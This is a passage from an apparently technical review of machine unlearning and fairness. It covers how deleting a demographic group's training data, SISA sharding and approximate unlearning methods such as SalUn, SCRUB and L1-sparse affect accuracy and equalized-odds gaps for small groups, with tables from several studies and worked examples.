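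De Min and colleagues also deleted 10% and 90% of each group's data. The table shows how many points of accuracy the group lost after the model was retrained.

| Group | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 2.3 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.2 | 7.2 | 14.2 |
| Black people aged 20 to 29 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 31.9 |

When 90% of the data from young Black adults was deleted, the FairFace model's accuracy for that group fell from 69.0% to 37.1%, while its overall accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The 10% column is closer to what ordinary deletion requests might do, though even that would require requests to be far more concentrated in one group than anyone has measured. The losses in that column are all under three points, which are hard to distinguish from chance with three runs.

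The size of the group matters as well as the fraction that leaves. De Min and colleagues compared CelebA's rarest group, blond men, with its largest, women who aren't blond. Deleting 90% of each cut the rarest group's share from 0.8% to 0.1% and the largest group's from 44% to 7%. They write that the rarest group lost about 20 points, although their table for deletions from blond men alone gives the 15.7 shown above. The largest group was only mildly affected. CelebA has about 163,000 training images, so roughly 7,000 pictures of the women remained, compared with about 140 of the blond men. The women also benefited because "not blond" is the correct label for most of the dataset, so a model will tend to predict it in uncertain cases.

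#### What the deletions did to the labels

These experiments exaggerate one part of the problem. Because "blond" is both the label and part of what defines the group, deleting blond men lowers the proportion of men in the data who are blond, from about 2% to 1%. A model that fits the remaining data well should therefore label fewer men blond. If men of every hair colour withdrew at the same rate, that proportion would stay the same.

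For the same reason, the 12.5-point loss on FairFace is a poor estimate of what would happen if Black people of all ages withdrew. When half of the Black people in their twenties leave the training data but Black people of other ages stay, the model learns that a Black face is less likely to belong to someone in their twenties. It may then guess a neighbouring age in doubtful cases, which would lower accuracy for Black people in their twenties and could raise it for those in their thirties.

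De Min and colleagues spread the deletions more widely. They removed half the FairFace images from nine groups (three age bands in each of three ethnic groups), then from 25 groups (five age bands in each of five). With nine groups, accuracy for the depleted groups fell from 72.5% to 60.4%, and the equalized odds gap grew from 1.1 to 5.6 points. With 25 groups, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 56.0%, but the gap grew only from 1.6 to 1.9 points. Many groups can get worse together, so a steady gap doesn't rule out harm.

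#### The people who left and the people like them

"The group that left" can mean the people who deleted their data or everyone who resembles them. The figures so far are for the second meaning, because they come from test images that neither model had trained on. Accuracy fell more on the deleted images themselves. In FairFace, it fell from 79.0% with the original model to 57.8% with the retrained one, a loss of 21.2 points, compared with 12.5 points for unseen people in the same group. In Waterbirds, it fell from 84.5% to 52.4%, more than four times the loss on unseen images.

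The extra loss on the deleted examples is expected when unlearning works. The original model had partly memorised them, while the retrained model treats them like any others from the group. Only the loss on unseen people is a fairness side effect, and it affects people who didn't request any deletion. Orsingher and colleagues likewise measure fairness only on invented people outside the training data.

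### When the gap narrows

Oesterling and colleagues found a case in which losing a minority's data made a model look fairer. They used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features to produce a probability, on three datasets:

- COMPAS, where the task is to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend
- Adult, US census data from which the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year
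- HSLS, a survey of American high school students and their parents

The researchers deleted records from each dataset either at random, only from the racial minority, or only from the racial majority. They then retrained the model, and repeated the process five times. Random and majority deletions went up to 20% of the dataset, but minority deletions stopped at 10% because there were too few minority records to delete more.

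Overall accuracy was almost useless as a warning. With ordinary training, none of the reported deletions changed it by more than 0.2 points. About 10% of the people in the Adult dataset belong to the minority, so deleting 10% of the dataset, all from that group, removes practically the whole group. After that deletion, the retrained model's overall accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 82.1% before.

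On Adult, the equalized odds gap narrowed as the minority's records were removed. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that a model can generalise better from part of a dataset, especially if the removed examples were outliers. Another possibility is that training on the minority's records made the model underestimate their incomes. If fewer minority members earn over $50,000, the model learns to give lower scores for features that are common among them, and it then misses many of their high earners. Without those records, it applies the majority's pattern to everyone.

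Retraining could narrow the equalized odds gap while making the model less accurate for the group that left, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 12% of the minority are high earners. The original model correctly identifies 60% of the majority's high earners and 40% of the minority's. It wrongly labels 10% of the majority's other members and 4% of the minority's as high earners. The equalized odds gap is the average of the differences between the groups, 0.20 and 0.06, which is 0.13. After retraining without the minority's data, the majority's rates stay the same, but the minority's rise to 55% and 9%. The gap falls to 0.03, but accuracy for the minority also falls, from 89.3% to 86.7%, because the model now mislabels more of the people who aren't high earners, and they make up 88% of the group.

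Whether this is good news depends on how someone uses the predictions. If a bank lends to predicted high earners, it will approve more qualified minority applicants, but also more who may struggle to repay. In COMPAS, a positive prediction marks someone as likely to reoffend, so a similar rise would wrongly label more people as dangerous. A gap can also narrow because the majority's results get worse, which helps nobody. The improvement would be genuine if the deleted records were misleading outliers, but we can't tell which of these happened from the gap alone.

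Adult may also be a dataset in which a group's own records matter little. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to it, halving the number of women barely changed the predicted error for women. They used a different kind of model and grouped people by sex instead of race, so this is only weak evidence for the explanation.

### Which groups depend on their own data

A small group, or one that a model already serves badly, will not necessarily suffer most from deletion. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that neither trait reliably predicted how much a group's results depended on its share of the training data.

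In one study, researchers took models trained on a random part of each dataset and trained the last layer further on sets of a fixed size, with one group making up anything from 0% to 100% of the examples. A model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any of them. But a model that classifies skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training left that source out.

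Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model represents the groups. Before making a decision, a neural network converts each image into a list of numbers. If older and younger patients with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, what the model learns from one group also works for the other. Otherwise, the model needs examples of both. The researchers measure how much the lists differ with the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two groups' lists have identical distributions and 1 when the distributions don't overlap.

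They also prove a limit on the harm. Suppose two models share the same internal representation but have final layers trained on different mixes of groups. If the distance between the groups is at most $\varepsilon$ for each true label, then for any group $g$,

$$|\text{Acc}'_g - \text{Acc}''_g| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|,$$

where the accuracies on the right are for everyone. With a distance of 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, a group could gain or lose at most four points. The guarantee is less useful for very small groups, because estimates of the distance tend to be too high when there are few examples. One group in the skin data had only 60.

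This could explain why blond men lost so much in CelebA. The original model recognised about 41% of blond men but about 86% of blond women, so it evidently treated the two groups differently, and pictures of blond women could not fully replace the missing pictures of blond men.

In the medical images, demographic groups were generally less distinct than groups defined by how the image was taken, such as the angle of an X-ray. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race made little difference, while balancing it by imaging procedure or angle raised average group accuracy by two or three points. On this evidence, a hospital might lose many records from one ethnic group with little effect on an X-ray model's accuracy for that group. The researchers caution that results for broad categories such as "white" and "non-white" don't rule out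 effects on narrower groups.

The main experiments by Alloula and colleagues differ from deletion in two ways. They kept the total amount of data fixed, replacing a shrinking group's examples with examples from other groups. They also started from a model that had seen every group, so a group missing from the later training could still have shaped the internal representation. Retraining after a deletion request would remove that influence too. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with all the layers trained further and with models trained from scratch. The same pattern held, but a group's error depended on its share up to ten times as strongly as when only the last layer changed, so results from adapting a finished model may understate the harm from real retraining.

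### Which members leave, and who follows them

These experiments all remove group members at random, but real people have reasons for leaving. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, study how far requesters could lower a model's accuracy by choosing deletions for that purpose. They rank training examples by Shapley value, which measures an example's average contribution when added to different subsets of the data. In their image classification tests, deletions guided by this ranking reduced accuracy clearly more than the same number of random deletions.

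This is a worst case, and it concerns overall accuracy rather than accuracy for any one group. But it shows that removing the same number of people from two groups of the same size could have quite different effects on the model. If the patients who withdraw from a hospital's dataset are mostly those with a rare form of a disease, the model may lose nearly everything it had learned about that form. If they are typical patients, the remaining patients' data can largely make up for the loss.

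Oesterling and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which deletions make a model worse for a group, which leads more of its members to delete their data. Cianfarani and Cohen call deletion requests "adaptive" when people can see how the model has changed before they decide whether to make one.

If half the small group in the single-number example left in each round of such a loop, its error would rise from 0.81 to 0.90, then 0.95, then 0.97, so each departure would do less damage than the one before. The noise from having few examples would instead do more damage each round. In the pay example, that part of the error would roughly double at each step as the group shrank from 100 members to 50, 25 and 12.

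The loop also requires people to respond to bad results by withdrawing their data, which is more likely in some settings than in others. Someone who gets poor film recommendations may close their account and ask for their data to be erased. A loan applicant has less reason to, because the bank will still use its model to assess their next application, and the model will have been trained on even less data about people like them.

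## Does splitting the training data to make deletion cheap harm small groups?

Splitting the data can harm small groups because each model then trains on only a few of their members. This harm occurs even if no one ever asks for deletion. Experimental results differ on how much it matters, partly because the experiments use different measures and mostly study large groups.

### How SISA works

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training so that a deletion request affects only a small part of the system.

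1. The bank divides the records at random into 20 shards of 500, with each customer in only one shard.
2. It divides each shard into five slices of 100.
3. It trains a separate model on each shard, beginning with one slice and adding the others in turn. Before adding each slice, it saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint.
4. To assess a loan applicant, it runs all 20 models and takes the majority decision.

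If a customer whose record is in the fourth slice of a shard asks for deletion, the bank erases the record, reloads the checkpoint saved before that slice and retrains that shard's model from there. The other 19 models stay as they are because they were not trained on the record.

With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on a dataset of house-number images 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand categories, the same set-up was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests. Top-5 accuracy, the share of predictions where the right label is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points.

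Sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three deletion requests per shard. With 60 random requests and 20 shards, each shard has a 95% chance of containing a deleted record, so the bank has to retrain nearly everything.

After a deletion, SISA produces the same 20 models the bank would have had if it had trained them the same way without that record. Comparing the models before and after the deletion therefore measures only the effect of losing the data. To measure the effect of splitting the data, an analyst has to compare the 20 models with a single model trained on the same records.

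### Forty people in twenty shards

If a group has $n$ members and the bank spreads them at random over $S$ shards, each shard holds $n/S$ of them on average. The chance that a given shard holds none is about

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^n.$$

With 40 people and 20 shards, each shard has two members of the group on average, and the chance that a given shard has none is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. The bank should expect two or three shards with no members of the group and another five with exactly one. The table shows how these figures change with the number of shards and if half the group leaves.

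| Shards | Average per shard, 40 members | Chance of none | Average per shard, 20 members | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.01% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.5% | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 2 | 13% | 1 | 36% |

Random sharding keeps the group's share of each shard the same on average, so its weight in training doesn't change, but each model sees fewer of its members. Suppose the group repays loans in an unusual pattern, and a model needs at least three examples to learn it. A single model trained on all 40 members would learn the pattern. With 20 shards, only six or seven would hold three or more members, and the other models would outvote those that had learned it.

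Voting helps when the models' errors are random, because many of the errors cancel out. But a model with too few examples of a group tends to apply the majority's pattern to it. Thirteen models that do this will make similar mistakes, which a vote won't correct. If the bank knows who belongs to the group, it can put exactly two members in each shard. This avoids shards with no members of the group, but each model still has only two examples to learn from.

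Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022), in *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, found that SISA loses more accuracy when data is scarce. They split text datasets into five shards and trained small add-on modules for BERT, a language model. With 60,000 examples per dataset, a fifth of them kept for testing, accuracy fell from 93% to 92% on judging film reviews and from 75% to 70% on classifying how two sentences relate. With less data, SISA fell much further behind ordinary BERT. They suspect that each model overfits its current slice because it trains on that slice several times before the next is added. They measured only overall accuracy, but a small group's examples are scarce even in a large dataset.

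### Tests on income, bank and court records

Zhang and colleagues compared how SISA, AmnesiacML and full retraining affect demographic groups. They used a small neural network with one hidden layer and three datasets: Adult (48,842 people, grouped by sex and by race), Bank (45,211 customers, grouped by age) and COMPAS (7,215 defendants, grouped by sex and by race). They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing and averaged the results over five splits.

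SISA was trained with 5, 10, 15 and 20 shards before any data was deleted. More shards moved the disparate impact ratio closer to 1 for race in Adult and age in Bank, but further from 1 for sex in Adult and COMPAS. The number of slices made no noticeable difference. Accuracy fell by up to about 10% on Adult and Bank compared with a single model. It didn't clearly fall on COMPAS, perhaps because that dataset has few useful features.

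Next, Zhang and colleagues deleted 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the records at random, using five shards of one slice each. No method was consistently fairer than the others. SISA's fairness scores changed least after deletion, and AmnesiacML's were the most likely to get worse. Results on Bank varied widely for every method, which they attribute to its imbalance. By their count, only 963 of its customers have the negative label, so a test set would contain fewer than 200 of them.

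AmnesiacML has particular trouble with random deletion requests because it reverses the update from every batch that contained a deleted record. In batches of 64, deleting 1% of records at random affects 47% of the batches, and deleting 5% affects 96%. Reversing that many updates would undo most of the training, so a company would have to train the model further afterwards or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, put the records of people likely to request deletion in the same batches.

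In the last experiment, the researchers deleted half of either the privileged or the unprivileged group. They also tried placing people likely to delete their data in the same shards, assuming the company knew which group these people would come from. This version of SISA had the best disparate impact score in nine of ten cases (five pairs of dataset and characteristic, each tested separately with deletions from each group). Placing likely deleters in the last slices also tended to beat full retraining, but by less. AmnesiacML stayed close to full retraining, whose fairness scores hardly changed.

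### What a good disparate impact score can hide

Random mistakes can improve a model's disparate impact ratio. Suppose a bank's model approves 30% of men and 10% of women, a ratio of 0.33. If the bank replaces a random fifth of the model's decisions with coin flips, the approval rates rise to 34% for men and 18% for women, and the ratio rises to 0.53. The equalized odds gap also shrinks by a fifth, even though no one's decision was made more carefully.

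Bank is an even clearer case, because about 98% of its customers have the favourable label by Zhang and colleagues' count. A model that learned nothing about the customers and gave everyone that label would be about 98% accurate and would score perfectly on all four of the study's fairness measures.

Random mistakes can't fully explain the nine wins, though. Before the deletions, SISA was already less accurate than a single model, but it was not consistently fairer. Its fairness improved when the researchers gathered one group in the same shards.

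One possible explanation is that a model trained only on men cannot learn that sex predicts income. Women make up about a third of Adult, so if they are grouped together in a five-shard system, they fill fewer than two shards. At least three of the five models then train only on men, and their votes decide the result. The system applies the men's pattern to women, which brings the selection rates for men and women closer together. This could mean that it correctly labels more of the high-earning women, wrongly labels more of the others, or both, as with the minority in Adult after its records were deleted.

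Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only for everyone together, though separate figures for men and women would help to settle this. They also convert the fairness scores to absolute values, so any change in direction is lost. The ten cases all come from three datasets, so they are not ten independent tests.

### Minority classes and minority groups

Koch and Soll reach a much less favourable conclusion in *No Matter How You Slice It*, listed in dblp's *SaTML 2023*. According to its subtitle, unlearning with SISA "Comes at the Expense of Minority Classes". A class is a label the model predicts, such as a disease, while a demographic group is a set of people who may have any label.

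Sharding affects rare classes more severely than small demographic groups. A model whose shard has no examples of a rare disease always votes for another diagnosis. With 40 examples in 20 shards, two or three models would have no examples, and most of the others would have trained on only one or two. A model whose shard has no members of an ethnic group can still make predictions about them from everyone else's records. If the group's illnesses look like everyone else's, those predictions may be just as good.

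The two problems combine when a label is rare within a small group. If 12% of the 40 people are high earners, at least 15 of the 20 shards have none of these roughly five people. The group's true positive rate could fall sharply, but its overall accuracy might barely change, because a model that labelled every member a low earner would still be 88% accurate for the group.

The amount of data also matters. Even with 20 shards, each shard of Adult would hold roughly 600 women. Zhang and colleagues' finding that sharding had no clear effect on fairness therefore applies to groups with many examples in every shard. It doesn't conflict with a finding that sharding harms rare classes, and it is weak evidence that sharding is safe for a group of 40.

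### Language models split into shards

*FairSISA* (Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues, 2023) tested sharding on three language models, BERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT2, which classified about 20,000 social media posts as toxic or normal. It compared a single model with SISA systems of 3, 5 and 7 shards, averaging over five runs. It left out SISA's slices because checkpoints of large language models take up too much storage.

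Accuracy generally fell as the number of shards rose, but the equalized odds gap changed unpredictably. For BERT, the gap between posts that mention religion and posts that don't was consistently wider with three shards than with a single model. For DistilGPT2, sharding widened the gap between posts that mention race and other posts. These changes come from splitting the data, since no data was deleted.

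Kadhe and colleagues grouped posts by topic rather than by author. A post that mentions Islam may come from a Muslim or from someone insulting Muslims, and either might later ask for it to be deleted. They also combined all religions into one group because most of the narrower groups were small and overlapped. They found that sharding can change fairness even for a broad group, but they didn't measure the effect on a small one.

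#### Correcting the votes

Kadhe and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by adjusting the system's outputs after training. They adapted a method by Hardt, Price and Srebro that randomly changes some predictions, with probabilities that depend on the prediction and the group. For example, it might change 10% of "toxic" predictions to "normal" for posts that mention religion. The method sets these probabilities to minimise errors while equalising the true positive and false positive rates of the two groups.

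A SISA system can apply this correction to the final vote, to each model's prediction before the vote, or to the whole pattern of votes. Correcting each model's prediction generally gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and correcting the final vote generally gave the worst. Kadhe and colleagues proved that correcting the whole pattern gives the most accurate predictions possible from the models' votes and the group label with equal error rates. In the experiments, this method generally had the highest accuracy and a moderate gap.

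That proof assumes the company knows how often each pattern of votes occurs for each group and true label. With $S$ shards, the company has to choose $2^{S+1}$ rates, which is 256 for seven shards but about 2.1 million for 20. A group of 40 people could show at most 40 vote patterns. All three corrections also require knowing the group of every new case. A word search can find posts that mention religion, but a bank would have to know each applicant's ethnicity.

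### Gathering people by expected deletion or similarity

Random sharding spreads deletion requests over many shards. If a company can predict who will ask for deletion, it can put those people in a few shards and keep them out of the rest. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this for a company whose users live in several countries and ask for deletion at different rates. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues instead put the people likely to ask in the last slices, which made retraining several times faster than putting them in the first.

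There is little evidence on who asks for deletion, so a company may assign users to shards by a rough substitute such as nationality. If it puts most of its French users in two shards out of 20, the models trained on those shards may learn a lot about French users, but the other 18 can outvote them. If half of the French users then leave, the two models get worse, but the system's decisions may hardly change because those models were already being outvoted. An audit comparing results before and after the deletions would find little harm, even though the system had served French users badly from the start. By contrast, when De Min and colleagues retrained a single model without much of one group's data, that group's accuracy visibly fell.

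Kadhe and colleagues' results suggest that uneven shards can be much less fair than random ones. For BERT, they built one shard with equal numbers of toxic and normal posts that did and didn't mention religion, and divided the remaining posts at random among the other shards. Before any correction, the equalized odds gap was much larger than with ordinary random sharding, but their corrections reduced it substantially.

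An invented example shows how a balanced shard could do this. Of 12,000 posts split among three shards, 4,000 mention religion, and 2,800 of those (70%) are toxic. The balanced shard takes 1,000 toxic and 1,000 normal posts about religion. The other two shards share the remaining 1,800 toxic and 200 normal ones, so 90% of their posts about religion are toxic. The models trained on those two shards will therefore connect religion with toxicity more strongly than a model trained on all the posts, and together they form a majority when the three models vote.

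This may also explain why uneven shards helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but hurt in the toxic-text experiment. Models trained on shards made up entirely of men or entirely of women can't learn the relationship between sex and income. The leftover shards in the toxic-text experiment exaggerate the relationship between religion and toxicity. If so, the effect of gathering a group together depends on its members' labels and on who else is in their shards.

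In *IDSISA*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on all the data, use its internal representations to sort similar examples into clusters, and put each cluster largely in one shard. Within a cluster, they try to keep together the examples that most affect the model's predictions. A typical deletion then requires retraining two to five of ten shards, instead of eight or nine with random sharding. But total unlearning time stayed within 7% of ordinary SISA's.

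IDSISA also uses the unaffected models as teachers. Each affected model trains on its remaining data and on matching the teachers' average predictions, with equal weight on each. This can restore general knowledge that a small shard lacks. But if the deleted data came from a group concentrated in the affected shards, the teachers have trained on few people from that group and may pass on the majority's patterns to the models trained on most of the group's data. S K and colleagues tested IDSISA on everyday objects, clothing and film reviews. These datasets have no demographic groups, so the tests can't show whether this happens.

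Clustering is most likely to keep a group together when a model represents it differently from everyone else. According to Alloula and colleagues' work on medical images, the results of such groups also depend most on their own data. A group that resembles the majority will probably be spread over many clusters, but being outvoted would harm it less.

*SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the separation between shards by letting a model also use some data from linked shards. Linking the shards that hold a small group's members could give each model more examples of that group to learn from. But deleting one person's record then means retraining every model that used it.

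## Do approximate methods add errors of their own?

Approximate methods can make a model worse or better for a group than full retraining would. In tests by De Min and colleagues, accuracy for the depleted group ranged from 24 points below the retrained model's to 14 points above it. The largest gains came with signs that the deleted data still influenced the model.

### How the methods work

An approximate method adjusts the original model's parameters, and those same parameters also produce everyone else's predictions. Suppose a bank uses logistic regression, which gives each applicant a score $\theta \cdot x$ (a weighted sum of their features $x$) and converts it into a probability $p$ of repaying. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs training in reverse by moving the parameters in the direction that increases the error on the forget set. If a deleted customer with features $x_f$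 had repaid, one step of size $\eta$ changes another applicant's score by

$$-\eta\,(1-p_f)\,(x_f \cdot x').$$

The product $x_f \cdot x'$ is usually largest for people whose features resemble the deleted customer's, so they lose the most. The factor $1-p_f$ grows as the model gets worse at predicting the deleted customer's outcome, so each step is larger than the last. Gradient ascent therefore has no natural end point, and an engineer has to decide when to stop. Driving accuracy on the forget set to zero would go much too far, since even the model that De Min and colleagues retrained on FairFace was right about more than half of that set.

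SalUn gives the deleted examples random labels. De Min and colleagues' version adjusts only the half of the network's weights that the deleted examples affect most, alternating between those randomly labelled examples and the correctly labelled retained ones. If a bank did this to 100 customers who had repaid, about 50 would be labelled defaulters, and the model would learn that people with similar finances are riskier than they are. The retained records of similar customers correct this, but a small group may have few of them left.

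SCRUB pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's outputs, while further training on the retained set preserves its general accuracy. De Min and colleagues stopped pushing after three, five or seven passes through the forget set. The effect on people similar to those in the forget set may depend on how often the original model was right about the deleted examples. Moving away from its answers creates errors if it was usually right, but can correct errors if it was usually wrong and there are only two labels.

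L1-sparse trains the original model further on only the retained set, with a penalty on the total absolute size of the parameters. The penalty shrinks to zero by the end of training. It removes parameters that do little to reduce the average error, which can include those that matter only to a small group. Suppose a parameter lowers the error by 0.5 for each member of a group and does nothing for anyone else. If the group is 0.8% of the data, the average benefit is 0.004. If half the group leaves, the average benefit falls to about 0.002. A penalty of 0.003 for that parameter would leave the parameter in place before the deletion but remove it afterwards. With a weak penalty, however, the model stays close to the original and may keep much of what it learned from the deleted data.

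A Newton step calculates where retraining would end up and jumps there. It treats the error surface as a bowl whose curvature stays the same everywhere. For parameters $\theta^*$ trained on all the data, the update is

$$\theta^- = \theta^* + H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta^*),$$

where $\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$ is the slope of the forget set's total error and $H$ is the matrix of curvatures of the retained set's total error. (With a penalty on large parameters, both include a term for it.)

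If the error is such a bowl, the step reproduces retraining exactly. In the earlier example, a model uses one number for everyone, with 90 records at 0 and 10 at 1. If five of the 1s are removed, their errors have a total slope of −9 and the error on the remaining records has a curvature of 190. The step therefore moves the number from 0.10 to $0.10 - 9/190 = 0.053$, the same value that retraining gives.

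The curvature of logistic regression's loss changes with the model's parameters, so a single Newton step falls short. Suppose a logistic model with only a base rate is trained on 100 records, ten of them 1s, so that its estimate starts at 10%. Removing five of the 1s should lower the estimate to 5.3%, but the Newton step lowers it only to 6.2%. Removing nine should lower it to 1.1%, but the step reaches only 4.0%. The shortfall is worst when most of a group is removed. The Newton step also requires a matrix of second derivatives, which is far too large for most neural networks. For a network with 11 million parameters, it would have about 120 trillion entries.

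### Accuracy compared with retraining

De Min and colleagues tested L1-sparse, SalUn and SCRUB on the same deletions they used for retraining. The table shows the depleted group's accuracy after half its examples were removed, with the method effect in brackets.

| Group | Retrained | L1-sparse | SalUn | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (CelebA) | 34.4 | 30.4 (−4.0) | 30.6 (−3.8) | 35.9 (+1.5) |
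| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 49.4 | 48.8 (−0.6) | 39.3 (−10.1) | 41.7 (−7.7) |
| Black people aged 20 to 29 (FairFace) | 58.7 | 69.4 (+10.7) | 60.3 (+1.6) | 61.3 (+2.6) |
| One group of sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 50.8 | 42.0 (−8.8) | 35.1 (−15.7) | 47.6 (−3.2) |

No method is consistently better or worse than retraining. L1-sparse has the largest gain in the table and one of the larger losses. SCRUB pushes the model away from the original model's answers, which may do the most harm where those answers were right. The original model classified 84.5% of the forget set correctly in Waterbirds, where the group lost 7.7 points under SCRUB, but only 41.9% in CelebA, where the group gained slightly. This is only a possible explanation, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

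As with retraining, overall accuracy can hide the harm. On Waterbirds, SCRUB's was 86.9%, slightly higher than the retrained model's 86.5%.

The next table gives the results for smaller and larger deletions. It includes the data-loss effect for comparison.

| Group and share deleted | Data-loss effect | L1-sparse | SalUn | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men, 10% | −2.3 | −8.3 | −5.2 | +1.0 |
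| Waterbirds on land, 10% | −0.2 | +0.5 | −24.1 | −13.1 |
| Black people aged 20 to 29, 10% | −2.6 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Blond men, 90% | −15.7 | −1.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Waterbirds on land, 90% | −14.2 | +8.2 | −10.9 | −16.6 |
| Black people aged 20 to 29, 90% | −31.9 | +13.9 | +5.7 | +11.6 |

When a deletion is small, the unlearning method can affect accuracy more than the missing data does. Deleting 10% of the waterbirds on land removes only five images. Retraining without them barely changed accuracy for the group, but SalUn lowered it by another 24 points and SCRUB by another 13. De Min and colleagues note that five images give noisy estimates of the direction in which to adjust the model. SalUn's model had also overfitted. It classified every retained training image correctly but only 78.3% of the test images, compared with 87.1% for the retrained model. This result is more worrying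 than those for larger deletions because real requests will usually remove a small share of a group, but it comes from a tiny group of bird pictures.

#### How much of this is noise?

Each figure is an average over three runs. When half a group is deleted, only four of the twelve method effects are more than three times their standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. These are the effects of SalUn and SCRUB on Waterbirds, and of L1-sparse on FairFace and MultiNLI.

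SalUn's average on MultiNLI is especially misleading. Its accuracy for the group had a standard deviation of 24.9 points, which one run near 0% and two near 53% would produce. If so, SalUn did about as well as retraining in two runs and failed completely in the third. A company that runs the method once could get the failed model.

Small test groups add uncertainty that more training runs can't remove. CelebA's standard test set contains 7,715 images of men, by Haruna's counts. About 2% of them, or roughly 150, show blond men, so SCRUB's 1.5-point advantage over retraining amounts to two or three images.

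De Min and colleagues also searched for the best settings for each method. A company that uses an approximate method to avoid retraining has no retrained model to compare with, so it may choose worse settings.

#### Harm to other groups

An approximate method can also harm people outside the group it targets. One method in Haruna's 2026 experiments on CLIP, a "refusal vector", takes the direction that separates young women from everyone else and removes it from every image's representation. In one version of CLIP, accuracy fell by 34.5 points for both young women and older men and by 29.9 points for young men, but hardly changed for older women. Haruna removed no training data, so there is no retrained model from which to calculate a method effect.

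### Accuracy that comes from keeping the data

On FairFace, L1-sparse's accuracy on the forget set was 16.3 points higher than the retrained model's, which is the sign of partial removal described earlier. L1-sparse was also more accurate for people in the group whom it had never seen, so memorised images don't explain the whole difference.

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, by Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), distinguishes memorisation, which affects the deleted examples themselves, from "property generalization", which affects predictions about new examples. Comparing accuracy on the forget set with accuracy on unseen members of the same group helps to tell the two apart.

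| Model (FairFace) | Forget set | Unseen members of the group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0 | 71.2 | +7.8 |
| Retrained | 57.8 | 58.7 | −0.9 |
| L1-sparse | 74.1 | 69.4 | +4.7 |
| SalUn | 66.6 | 60.3 | +6.3 |
| SCRUB | 65.4 | 61.3 | +4.1 |

The retrained model is about equally accurate on the deleted images and on unseen members of the group, as expected. All three approximate methods are more accurate on the deleted images, so each probably retains some information about them. SalUn's accuracy on unseen members of the group is within two points of the retrained model's, which would normally suggest successful unlearning, but it keeps most of the original model's advantage on the deleted images.

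For L1-sparse, 10.7 of the 16.3 points also appear on unseen people, which leaves 5.6 specific to the deleted images. The 10.7 points are harder to judge because they could come either from general knowledge about young Black adults that the original model learned from the deleted photographs, or from L1-sparse making better use of the remaining photographs. Under the usual standard, keeping that general knowledge would count as incomplete removal even if L1-sparse had forgotten every individual face.

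On Waterbirds, SCRUB seems to have forgotten too little and also lost accuracy on unseen members of the group. It classified 60.7% of the forget set correctly, compared with 52.4% for the retrained model, and its accuracy on unseen members was 7.7 points lower than the retrained model's. But the forget set has only 28 images, so the 8.3-point difference is between two and three images.

De Min and colleagues also used a membership inference test, but on FairFace it identified only 0.9% of the forget set as unseen by the retrained model, instead of the correct 100%. An unlearned model could therefore match the retrained model's score whether or not it had forgotten anything.

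### Do similar parameters guarantee similar fairness?

Researchers sometimes judge an unlearned model by how close its parameters are to a retrained model's. Goel and colleagues proved that two networks can have almost the same parameters and overall accuracy, yet differ completely in fairness.

A small version of their construction has four layers and two features. The model approves anyone with a positive score. In the majority, qualified people have features $(1, 0)$ and unqualified people have $(-1, 0)$. In the minority, qualified people have $(1, -1)$ and unqualified people have $(-1, 1)$. The first network ignores the second feature, so its score equals the first feature and it classifies everyone correctly.

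The second network differs in one parameter, which gives the second feature a weight of 0.001 in the first layer instead of 0. In both networks, each of the three later layers multiplies the second feature's signal by 11, so its final weight in the second network is $0.001 \times 11^3 = 1.331$. A qualified member of the minority now scores $1 - 1.331 = -0.331$ and an unqualified one scores $+0.331$, so the model is wrong about the whole minority and still right about the whole majority. If the minority is 1% of the population, overall accuracy is 99%.

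Enough amplification in the later layers can produce this result, however small the difference in the first layer. Deeper networks need less amplification per layer. With ten later layers, doubling the signal in each would be enough, because $0.001 \times 2^{10} = 1.024$. The proof shows only that such pairs of networks exist, not that any unlearning method would produce one.

#### A guarantee for linear models

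Oesterling and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for models with a single layer, such as logistic regression. If the parameters of the unlearned and retrained models are at most $\kappa$ apart, then

$$\text{EO}_{\text{unlearned}} \le \text{EO}_{\text{retrained}} + c\,F_d(\mu), \qquad \mu \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\kappa}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, scaled so that every person lies inside a ball of radius 1. $F_d(\mu)$ is the share of the ball's volume within a distance $\mu$ of a flat cut through its centre. It limits how much of the ball the two models can classify differently. In full,

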